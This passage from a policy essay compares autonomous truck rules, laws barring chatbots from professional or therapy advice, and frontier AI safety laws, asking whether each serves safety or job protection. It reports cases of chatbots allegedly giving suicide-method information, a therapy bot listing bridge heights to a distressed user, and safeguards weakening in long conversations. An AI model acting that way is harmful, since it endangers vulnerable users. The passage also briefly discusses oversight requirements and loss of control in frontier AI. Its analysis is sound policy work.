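California's new rules also require a human driver, but only at first. A company must drive 500,000 miles with a test driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply to run driverless trucks commercially, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It can drive up to 400,000 miles of each stage in other states. It must also submit a safety case, which sets out the evidence that its vehicles are safe. Driverless trucks can't carry hazardous loads that need a warning placard, and they can use streets with a speed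 limit of 25 miles per hour or less only on a direct route to places such as depots.

Before approving commercial use, the DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the rules don't define this term. This leaves the decision to officials' judgement. A company could complete all its test miles and still not get a permit, and nobody can say in advance what crash rate would be low enough.

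The Teamsters sued in August 2026 to have the rules repealed. Teamsters California (2026) argued that the DMV had ignored the danger to other motorists. It also objected to the department's use of a shortcut meant for rules with first-year economic effects under $50 million, and to its claim that automated trucks would eliminate no jobs. The union says the rules could eventually put about 400,000 people out of work (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*).

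The claim about jobs may well be right, since a forecast of no job losses is hard to believe for a technology meant to replace drivers. But a better economic study wouldn't show whether the trucks crash less, so that part of the lawsuit serves workers and the public's right to information rather than road safety.

Days after the lawsuit, the companies Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test heavy trucks under the new rules (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). During his 2026 campaign for governor, Xavier Becerra promised to reverse the rules if elected.

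### What crash records can show

The best evidence on driverless vehicles comes from Waymo's robotaxis. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared these cars with human drivers in the same cities on similar types of road. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving any injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%).

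An earlier paper by the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, found about 0.6 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 2.8 for human drivers. Both papers appeared in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention, but the researchers worked for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage. The company had less control over the crash counts, which came from reports that a federal order requires.

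These results make it hard to argue that a car needs a human driver to be safe, at least where Waymo operates. They are much weaker evidence about trucks, because the cars drove mostly on city streets, while freight trucks spend most of their time on highways. Trucks also take longer to stop and do more damage in a crash. The Teamsters point out that trucks can be 16 times heavier than a robotaxi. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so such a truck at 65 miles per hour has about 75 times the energy of a robotaxi at 30.

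Driverless trucks also have a much shorter record, since regular commercial trips with no one on board began only in 2025, in Texas. In the US, large trucks are involved in roughly 0.4 injury crashes and 0.02 fatal crashes per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its trucks' fatal crash rate was no higher than the rate for large trucks overall, a company would need them to drive about 150 million miles without a fatal crash.

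California's million test miles are far too few to show that an automated system is as safe as human drivers. A system that caused injury crashes at three times the human rate would still have about a 30% chance of driving a million miles without one. In practice its chance would be higher, because a test driver would be on board for half the distance and might prevent some crashes. The safety case therefore matters more than the mileage, and its quality depends on how well the DMV can check it.

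The uncertainty is a good reason to restrict driverless trucks for now. Whether the law should require a person in the cab depends on what that person could do.

### Could the person on board take over in time?

Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers needed an average of 2.7 seconds to take over, and longer if they were holding a phone or doing another task. A truck at 65 miles per hour travels about 260 feet in that time. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds can respond in time if the system gives ten seconds' notice of roadworks, but not if it fails to detect a stopped car 200 feet ahead.

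Those studies often warned drivers that they had to take over, but a person supervising a truck must also notice failures that the system has missed. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an object in its path, either a stationary car or a bag of rubbish. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed into the object even though they had their eyes on it. Many had come to expect the car to react.

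In that experiment, most people prevented the crash. But a truck driver might watch a reliable system for months before it fails, and boredom and fatigue would have far longer to build up. In 2018 an automated test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Professional truck drivers may do better than the volunteers in these studies, most of which used cars or simulators.

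A driver on board can also help after a truck has stopped, for example by setting out warning triangles or checking a loose load. A roadside crew could do some of this, but it would take time to arrive.

The value of a supervisor depends heavily on how dangerous the truck would be alone. Suppose a driver costs 80 cents a mile, or $80 million over 100 million miles, and would prevent half of the fatal crashes:

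| Fatal crashes without a supervisor, per 100 million miles | Prevented by a supervisor | Cost per fatal crash prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | $8 million |
| 2 | 1 | $80 million |

US transport officials value preventing a death at more than $13 million. At that value, a supervisor would be worth paying for in the first case. In the second, where the rate is about the same as for human drivers, a supervisor would not be worth the cost unless the injuries prevented in other crashes made up the difference. The supervisor would probably also be less attentive in the second case. Nobody yet knows which row a new system belongs in, so it makes sense to require a supervisor at first and drop the requirement once the system's record is good enough.

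### A verdict on each clause

Weight limits mostly reflect the hazard, since a heavier vehicle does more damage. Colorado's limit of 26,001 pounds is also the weight at which federal rules generally start to require a commercial driver's licence, so it also marks where the drivers' trade begins. California's lower limit covers many delivery trucks, for which the argument from weight is weaker. The limits are consistent with either purpose, regulating risk or protecting jobs.

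Requiring an attentive driver in the driver's seat is reasonable risk regulation while a company is testing its vehicles. But the Colorado General Assembly's 2026 bill required the person on board to sit there only when the truck carried hazardous materials. With any other load, the person had to monitor the truck and be ready to intervene, but could do so from the passenger seat, where it is hard to steer or brake. The drafters evidently understood that the driver's seat was safer. For ordinary freight, the clause guaranteed a job more reliably than useful supervision.

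Colorado's 2026 bill exempted trucks that carry a crash cushion and park behind road crews to absorb the impact if another driver fails to stop. Automating these trucks takes a person out of danger, so the exemption clearly serves safety, though it also eliminates some driving jobs.

AB 316's requirements to report crashes and disengagements protect no jobs and would have given regulators useful data. Disengagement reports were a crude measure, however. The California DMV has since dropped its own disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. They counted precautionary takeovers along with real failures, and companies must now report the failures instead. The DMV made this change by regulation, which would have been harder if a statute had fixed the old measure. Colorado's bills had no reporting requirement,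 a surprising omission from safety legislation.

Colorado's 2025 bill had no review or end date, so the restriction would have stayed in place however safe driverless trucks proved to be. This is a strong sign of job protection. The 2026 bill was better because its rule would have expired unless legislators renewed it. It also gave the review to the State Patrol, which had testified against the 2025 bill (Colorado General Assembly, *Bill Summary For HB25-1122*, 2025). Sponsors who only wanted to keep the restriction would be unlikely to choose a reviewer that had opposed it, so the clause looks like risk regulation. But it also looks badly designed, because the State Patrol would have had no driverless heavy trucks in Colorado to study and no company reports to read.

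California's AB 316 directed the DMV to evaluate automated trucks' effect on both safety and employment, and then to recommend whether to keep requiring a human operator. The employment criterion is job protection, an aim made explicit in the bill's statement of intent, which listed "job security" alongside public safety. A truck with an excellent safety record could still have failed this review because of the jobs it would eliminate.

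Under the April 2023 text of AB 316, the DMV could not permit driverless trucks until a year after a legislative hearing on its report, and then only with the express approval of the legislature and the governor. The DMV had to write the report only if the legislature paid for it. Testing began in August 2026, so under that text the report would not have been due until August 2031, and no driverless truck could have operated commercially before the second half of 2032. Either the legislature or the governor could still have refused approval then, regardless of the evidence.

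This clause of AB 316 fits job protection better than risk regulation. Its supporters' distrust of the DMV could also explain it. A month after Newsom vetoed the bill, the department had to suspend Cruise's driverless robotaxi permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. But a legislature that distrusts a regulator can set a standard for it to apply, and AB 316 set none.

### A version that would serve safety alone

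A bill meant only to reduce crashes could keep the useful parts of these laws and replace the rest:

- While a company tests a heavy automated truck, a licensed driver sits in the driver's seat. The company limits the length of shifts and monitors whether the driver is paying attention.
- The company reports every crash and every serious system failure, and the regulator publishes the results.
- The regulator lifts the requirement for a company's trucks once it is 95% confident that they have a lower injury crash rate than human-driven trucks on comparable roads.
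- The whole requirement expires after five years unless the regulator finds, from published data, that removing the driver would make the roads more dangerous.

The third provision needs care because a good test driver hides the system's mistakes. If the driver brakes just in time, no crash is recorded. The regulator should therefore also count takeovers where a simulation shows that the truck would otherwise have injured someone, and an independent party should check the simulation.

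Companies could meet this threshold. If human-driven trucks have 0.4 injury crashes per million miles, a company with no injury crashes would need about 7.5 million miles. A company whose trucks caused half as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers would typically need about 30 million. A hundred trucks that each drove 100,000 miles a year would cover that in three years, so the five-year review would have real results to consider. Miles driven in Texas could count if the roads were similar.

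A threshold for fatal crashes would be more directly relevant, but meeting it would take so many miles that it would amount to a long ban. It is better to use injuries to decide when the driver can leave, deploy the trucks gradually, and let the regulator put drivers back if deaths are higher than expected. Major software changes should require new evidence, as changes to how and where a truck operates already do in California.

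Hazardous loads need a separate rule. One crash with a tanker of chlorine could kill far more people than an ordinary truck crash, and such disasters are so rare that even 30 million miles of driving would provide almost no evidence about them. Keeping a driver in the seat may therefore be worth the cost for longer with these loads, a view reflected in both Polis's proposed compromise and the Colorado bills.

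## Laws that bar AI chatbots from giving professional advice

Few laws on AI advice require a human to take part in the conversation, whereas a driver in a self-driving truck may catch its mistakes. Some of these laws bar chatbots from giving the advice, while others only bar them from posing as licensed professionals. The difference matters most to people who don't have access to a professional.

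### New York's S7263, clause by clause

Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced S7263 in April 2025. The original text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), barred anyone who ran a chatbot from letting it give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed practice if it came from a person.

The bill didn't define "substantive". In *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the law firm Perkins Coie expected courts to have trouble separating general information from professional practice. Some answers would probably have stayed legal. In 1967, New York's highest court allowed the sale of *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of legal forms and instructions by a non-lawyer, because it didn't advise any particular person. But a chatbot fits its answer to the user's situation, and the closer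 the fit, the more useful the answer is and the more it looks like the professional practice the bill would have banned.

The list of professions came from 13 articles of the state's Education Law, plus the law on attorneys. It included medicine, nursing, pharmacy, psychology and social work, but also veterinary medicine, architecture, engineering and land surveying.

A user could sue for actual damages, and for legal costs if the violation was wilful. Enforcement would therefore fall to courts rather than a professional board, which is a sign of risk regulation on the checklist. But the right to sue also gave companies a reason to keep their chatbots from giving advice, since they risked lawsuits over bad advice without earning anything extra for good advice.

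A company could not defend itself by showing that it had told users they were talking to a machine. This clause has a sensible purpose, since without it a company could let its chatbot pose as a doctor and rely on small print. But combined with a ban on advice, it also applied to chatbots that never posed as anyone. The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026), a memo opposing the bill, called this strict liability for "honest conduct".

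The last important clause excluded developers that license their chatbot technology to others. If a start-up had built a legal advice app on OpenAI's model, the start-up would have been liable, not OpenAI. Oliver Roberts, a law professor who also runs an AI company, objected in *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that this exempts the companies with the most control over a model's output. That objection is fair for the start-up's app but not for ChatGPT, where OpenAI would most likely have been liable because it runs the chatbot itself.

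### How the bill changed, and where it stands

In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (March 2026), Gonzalez wrote that people could still get general information and advice under the bill as long as the chatbot didn't present it as coming from a licensed professional. The bill's original text did not contain this condition.

Senators amended the bill in May to match that description. Under the amended New York State Senate text, an operator may not knowingly let a chatbot impersonate a practitioner of a listed profession. The operator isn't liable if a user deliberately gets around its safeguards. The amendment also removed the right to sue and left enforcement to the attorney general, who could seek up to $15,000 a day.

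By the checklist, this change points away from job protection, because the senators dropped the part that reserved work for professionals and kept the rule against deception. Someone mainly trying to keep clients for lawyers and doctors would have had little reason to accept it. But removing private suits weakened the bill for people who had already been harmed.

The Assembly version had more than 30 sponsors from both parties, and a Senate committee approved the original 6–0, according to StateScoop. A committee of the New York State Bar Association also backed the original, though lawyers stood to gain from it. But in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), the committee objected to the long list of professions, citing land surveying as one example, and asked legislators to start where health, safety or constitutional rights were most directly at stake.

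S7263 did not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* lists no floor vote and shows that the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, the day the legislature adjourned. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under a new number because 2026 was the second year of a two-year legislative cycle. NYSAFP's *2026 Health/Mental Hygiene End of Session Bill Summary* (2026) explains that this applies to all bills that failed to pass both houses.

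### Banning only the false claim

California took the narrower approach from the start. AB 489, which took effect in January 2026, bars AI systems from suggesting that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. The ban covers both advertising and the system's responses to users, according to Hooper Lundy's *California passes Legislation Addressing Misrepresentation from Chatbots*. Mia Bonta, who chaired the Assembly's health committee, wrote the bill, and the California Medical Association and the state branch of the Service Employees International Union sponsored it.

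Doctors and health workers wanted this law, and the Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025) said the law would let the health professions' own boards enforce it. These facts are much weaker signs of job protection here than they would be in a law that reserved a task for those professions, because a company can comply by changing its wording and go on answering the same questions.

When a chatbot falsely claims to hold a licence, buyers lose their main clue to quality. This is true in any trade, including land surveying, so the broad coverage of professions that was hard to defend in the original S7263 does no harm in the amended version.

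The American Psychological Association had warned federal regulators about chatbots "masquerading" as therapists, and S7263's sponsors cited that warning. But banning such impersonation doesn't prevent dangerous advice, because a chatbot can give the same advice without claiming to be a therapist.

### The therapy laws of Illinois and Nevada

Illinois and Nevada banned therapy by AI chatbots. Illinois's HB 1806, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

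The act has no provision for lifting the ban if a chatbot proves effective. Even if a company showed in several large trials that its chatbot relieved depression as well as therapists do, it would still be illegal to offer the product as therapy in Illinois.

One clause restricts therapists in a way that is hard to justify on safety grounds. They may let AI draft a treatment plan if they review it, but they may not let it "detect emotions or mental states", even if they review the results. A tool that flagged signs of suicidal thinking in a recorded session, for the therapist to check, would probably be illegal. The clause doesn't do much to protect therapists' jobs either, so the drafters may simply have distrusted the technology.

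The law exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that isn't presented as therapy. A priest or a fellow patient can therefore talk to a suicidal person without a licence. This also carries a risk, though a long-standing one, and the law's stated purpose includes respect for community and faith-based support.

Nevada's AB 406 took effect a month before the Illinois law. It bans AI systems "designed to provide" mental health care that only professionals may give, as well as claims that a system can provide such care, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). The bill began as a narrow ban on AI counselling in public schools, according to the Reason Foundation's critical commentary, *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*.

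Social workers were prominent in both states. NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada*, from the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, says the chapter "led the charge" and cites risks to public safety and to the integrity of licensed professionals. The IDFPR credits the Illinois chapter with helping to produce HB 1806. Committee minutes from the Nevada Legislature (2025) list Kyle Hillman, who spoke for the Illinois chapter on that law, as executive director of the Nevada chapter too. The Illinois bill passed both chambers unanimously and Nevada's passed the Assembly 42–0, so no organised group of potential users seems to have influenced the votes.

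One Illinois legislator, quoted by the Illinois House Democrats, also attacked companies for "shaving down healthcare expenses" with "non-human providers". A low price threatens therapists whatever the quality of the service, but it endangers patients only if the cheaper service is worse than what they would otherwise get.

### Italy's limit on professionals

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 covers every intellectual profession, including medicine, law, accountancy and surveying. Under Article 13, professionals may use AI only for instrumental and supporting tasks, and their own intellectual work must predominate. They must also tell clients in plain language which AI systems they use.

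The duty to inform clients helps them judge what they are paying for. The rule that human work must predominate is harder to defend as risk regulation. Suppose an accountant spends 20 minutes checking a tax return prepared by an AI system and finds no errors. The client has an accurate return, but the human work might not predominate, whether measured in hours or pages. The rule has no exception for tasks at which AI has proved more reliable than people.

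Like the Illinois limit on therapists' use of AI, Article 13 restricts existing professionals but may also benefit them, since it stops one accountant from using AI to take on the clients of ten others. It doesn't stop people from asking a chatbot for advice directly, because it regulates how professionals work and sets no rule for the companies that run chatbots.

### Evidence of harm

The best-known cases involve teenagers and suicide. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in 2024 after months of conversation with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, died in April 2025. His parents allege in a lawsuit that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help with a suicide note. OpenAI denies causing his death and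 says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

Governments have also begun to sue. Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states had sued OpenAI in October, accusing it of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults.

Lawsuits can show what a chatbot wrote to one person, but not how often chatbots make users' distress worse. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week, most of whom would presumably have been in distress anyway. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If 100 million Americans used chatbots and died by suicide at that rate, 14,000 users would die each year even if chatbots had no effect. A small increase or decrease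 in that number would matter far more than the known cases, but nobody has measured how chatbots affect it.

Researchers have instead tested what chatbots write. In a 2025 study led by Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND, researchers put 30 questions about suicide to each of three leading chatbots, repeating each question 100 times. None directly answered the questions clinicians rated most dangerous, but they were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. The study used single questions, whereas Raine's conversations went on for months. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges.

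Products sold for mental health can fail too. In another 2025 study, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere posed as a user who had just lost a job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. A therapy chatbot replied with the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers. The failure supports the concern behind the Illinois and Nevada laws but doesn't show that a ban is the best response.

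For physical illness, a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases, varied to produce 960 responses. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. The cases were invented, and real patients might have added details or gone to hospital anyway.

### Evidence of benefit

The strongest evidence for AI therapy is a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. Heinz and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. People on the waiting list improved much less.

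Those effects are large, but the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, and people who get any attention tend to do better than people who are told to wait. So the trial doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. The researchers also read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The trial is therefore evidence for a supervised chatbot, and a regulator could reasonably require the same supervision for a product on sale.

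AI medical advice did less well in a trial by Bean and colleagues, published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some could consult one of three AI models, while a control group used whatever they normally would.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
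|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used AI did no better than the control group. They often left out important details, and they didn't always pick the right suggestion when the chatbot gave several. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a chatbot by its exam scores. It is also weak support for a ban, because the control group, who used other sources, didn't make better decisions about where to go for care.

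There is less evidence on legal advice. A tenant could lose their home because a chatbot invented a deadline, or keep it because the chatbot answered correctly, and no trial of comparable size shows which happens more often.

### If the chatbot were silent

Roberts argued that S7263 would hurt people who represent themselves in court and might be a windfall for lawyers. The size of that windfall would depend on how many chatbot users could hire a lawyer instead. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Barring chatbots from giving legal advice wouldn't get most of these people a lawyer, so it would harm them without raising lawyers' incomes much.

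Similarly, only about half of American adults with a mental illness receive treatment in a given year. In a 2025 survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, McBain and colleagues found that 13% had used AI for mental health advice, and 93% of those had found it helpful. They may have felt helped without getting better, particularly if the chatbot tended to agree with them. But the finding suggests that many would look for another chatbot if a law removed the one they had.

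That makes a ban on specialised products risky. Suppose 1,000 people use a therapy app that harms 4% of them, or 40 people. A ban on the app sends them elsewhere:

| Where they go | People | Rate of harm | Number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human therapist | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| General chatbot | 500 | 6% | 30 |
| No help | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 64 |

With these invented figures, the ban does more harm than good unless the app harms more than 6.4% of its users. Even if all 500 people in the second row found a therapist instead, 44 people would come to harm, slightly more than with the app. The answer changes if the app is much worse than a general chatbot, as some have been. A legislator would need to know the actual rates, but the parts of the Illinois and Nevada laws that ban the service include no way of collecting them.

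### Does the scope fit the danger?

The laws differ widely in what they cover:

| Law | What it restricts | Does it reach general chatbots? | Can a system with a good record give advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S7263, original | Advice in the listed professions | Yes | No |
| S7263, amended | Impersonating a professional | Yes | Yes |
| AB 489 | Implying a health licence | Yes | Yes |
| HB 1806 | Offering therapy | Probably not, unless marketed as therapy | Not as therapy |
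| AB 406 | AI designed for mental health care | Mostly not | Not as mental health care |
| Law 132/2025 | Professionals' own use of AI | No | Only in support of a professional |

Setzer was using a companion chatbot and Raine a general-purpose one, and neither product was mainly a competitor to licensed therapists. The Illinois and Nevada bans apply to products that mainly compete with therapists, and probably still allow ChatGPT to have the same conversations as long as nobody calls them therapy. Illinois defines therapy to include services to "improve" someone's mental health, which might be broad enough to cover those conversations too, but the exemption for self-help makes that less likely.

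This mismatch fits job protection better than risk regulation. It could also arise because licensing agencies already police who may offer therapy and could extend that power to software more easily than they could regulate every chatbot. A product that calls itself therapy may also attract more vulnerable people and win more of their trust. But a company can avoid the ban by dropping the word "therapy", and perhaps its clinical staff too, which would leave users with a worse product.

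The original S7263 passes this test because it covered general chatbots, but its list of professions matched risk poorly. Wrong advice about a drug can kill within hours, while a mistake about a property line usually leads to a dispute with a neighbour. Bad engineering can kill too, but building departments already provide a second safeguard by generally requiring a licensed engineer's stamp before work starts.

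However, the list of professions in S7263 looks more like careless drafting than capture. A list written purely to protect jobs would probably have included accountants, who are well organised and do work that AI can increasingly take over, but S7263 left them out. It also left out midwives and chiropractors, whose work carries more physical risk than surveying, although the ban on medical advice might have covered some of the same questions. And it had no clear exemption for professionals' own use of AI. The Business Council warned that a doctor who used AI to draft notes could fall under the ban. A profession writing a law for its own benefit would be unlikely to leave out such an exemption.

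### A rule about the conversation

New York did enact a chatbot law in October 2026, and it targets harm more directly. S9051-B, sponsored by Gonzalez and Assembly Member Alex Bores, prohibits 12 kinds of unsafe feature when a chatbot talks to someone under 18. These include pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The attorney general enforces the law from January 2027.

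The law covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", a definition quoted in *2026 Legislative Session* (2026), a report by the mental health charity MHANYS. It therefore includes general chatbots as well as companions. Business groups complained about this breadth, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes the Business Council's warning that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. Companies must also check users' ages, which means users lose some privacy.

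City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026) reports that the banned features include unsupervised therapy, which may benefit therapists a little. The other bans don't reserve work for anyone. For example, a ban on encouraging self-harm applies whether or not a professional would otherwise have had the conversation, and a company can comply by making its chatbot safer.

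Adults get none of this protection, though they also turn to chatbots in a crisis. A similar rule for them could require companies to test how their chatbots respond in long conversations about suicide, publish the results, and report deaths and serious injuries they learn of. A therapy product could go on sale after a trial comparing it with ordinary care, provided staff were on call for emergencies, as in the Therabot study. The regulator could later relax the staffing requirement or withdraw the product, depending on its record.

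## Laws on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models

Frontier safety laws bind AI developers, so they don't help drivers or therapists keep their customers. Critics more often accuse AI companies of using such laws to keep out competitors.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes this threshold as identical in the two states. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

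Under SB 53, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) sets out, developers must:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks;
- publish a report on each new frontier model before they make it available to others;
- send their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
- report critical safety incidents to the same office.

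California requires incident reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. New York requires them within 72 hours. It also requires the largest developers to file a statement about their ownership and pay a share of the cost of administering these disclosures, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

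Both states define the harm by deaths, serious injuries and property damage. If a model put a million people out of work without injuring anyone, that would not count as a catastrophe under either law, because lost salaries are not property damage.

SB 53 does affect employment, in that it forbids developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger and gives the fullest protection to staff whose job is to manage such risks. It protects these employees' jobs only so that they can warn others. Like the miners' safety committees that Morantz studied, the rule relies on workers to notice hazards early. The company can still automate the same employee's job for reasons other than retaliation.

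The law also sets up a 14-member group to plan CalCompute, a public computing service for AI research, and gives labour organisations three of the seats. This lets unions help plan the service but gives them no power over how companies use AI.

### How the two laws do on the checklist

Neither law reserves for people any task that a machine could do, so there is no such restriction to lift once a system proves safe. A company could have an AI system write its framework and incident reports. State attorneys general enforce the laws, and they have no stake in any occupation that AI threatens. According to a California Legislature analysis, the sponsors of SB 53 were Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, which are all advocacy groups rather than unions or AI companies.

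The trigger depends on computing power and revenue, and it matches the hazard only roughly. Computing power is a reasonable guide to what a model can do, but revenue reflects what the company can afford, so a start-up with a dangerous model and few customers escapes the heaviest duties. An exemption unrelated to danger would normally suggest that a law isn't about risk, but this one helps small companies rather than incumbent workers.

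New York's RAISE Act originally counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. The 2026 amendment replaced this test with the revenue threshold and, according to Morrison Foerster, cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul had sought to scale the bill back after tech industry lobbying, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. The law did not reserve work for anyone, so these cuts suggest the influence of developers rather than workers.

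### SB 1047, the stricter bill that failed

SB 53 succeeded a tougher Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- write and follow a safety plan, and hire an outside auditor every year;
- be able to shut the model down completely;
- withhold the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage.

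If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the first fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, that would be $50 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation under SB 53.

Unions backed SB 1047, but its duties on developers would not have kept any union members in work. Newsom objected that the bill's trigger fit the hazard poorly, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 also covers only the largest models, and its only answer to his objection is that it requires less of developers.

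### Three federal bills

Congress had three serious proposals before it in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who checks the models | When officials can step in |
|---|---|---|
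| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | In an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Before release, which needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Before release, if a model fails federal standards or seems too dangerous |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its July version did not address employment. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it defined catastrophic risk much as California does. It also did not count falls in share prices as property damage, so investor losses alone would not have made economic disruption a catastrophe.

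That version also had much better rules for ending a restriction than the truck and therapy laws. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the order had to state the conditions for lifting it. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. These limits protect developers from restrictions that last longer than the danger, but they may also let a dangerous model return if officials can't assemble new evidence in time.

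Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would turn current practice into law. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model in mid-2026 at the government's request and waited for permission to launch it broadly. With a statutory licence, companies would know in advance which decisions need approval.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to reserving a task for humans. Hashim and colleagues quote a clause that would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". CAISI could use this clause to stop a company from handing all its AI research to AI systems.

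Such a rule fits risk regulation better than job protection. It would keep some researchers in jobs that their employers might otherwise automate, but it addresses the specific danger that AI systems could improve their successors faster than anyone can check the results. It requires no licence, and CAISI could reduce oversight as evidence accumulated. The rule would be closer to job protection if CAISI required a fixed number of researchers without assessing what they could detect. Doctors miss many AI errors, so CAISI would also have to test whether human overseers can catch the important failures.

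### A bill that counts harm to labour markets

The clearest mention of jobs is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy to measure how likely each advanced model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". These incidents include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

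Read literally, the clause covers only an incident that damages all three, though the drafters probably meant any one of them. The sponsors had workers in mind. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) lists "labor protections" among the concerns that the programme would track.

The labour clause has little effect for now. Developers must take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) when the department asks for them. They may not release a model until they comply, and violations carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But a developer that complies may release its model whatever the tests find, even if testers predict that the model would eliminate two million jobs.

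The clause could matter more later, because the department must recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days. That system may include licensing, and the department's plan must assess whether AI threatens competition "in labor markets". If Congress then required models to pass every test before release, a model could fail because it did people's work too well. A safer and more reliable model might do worse on the labor-market test than a faulty one, because more employers would use it.

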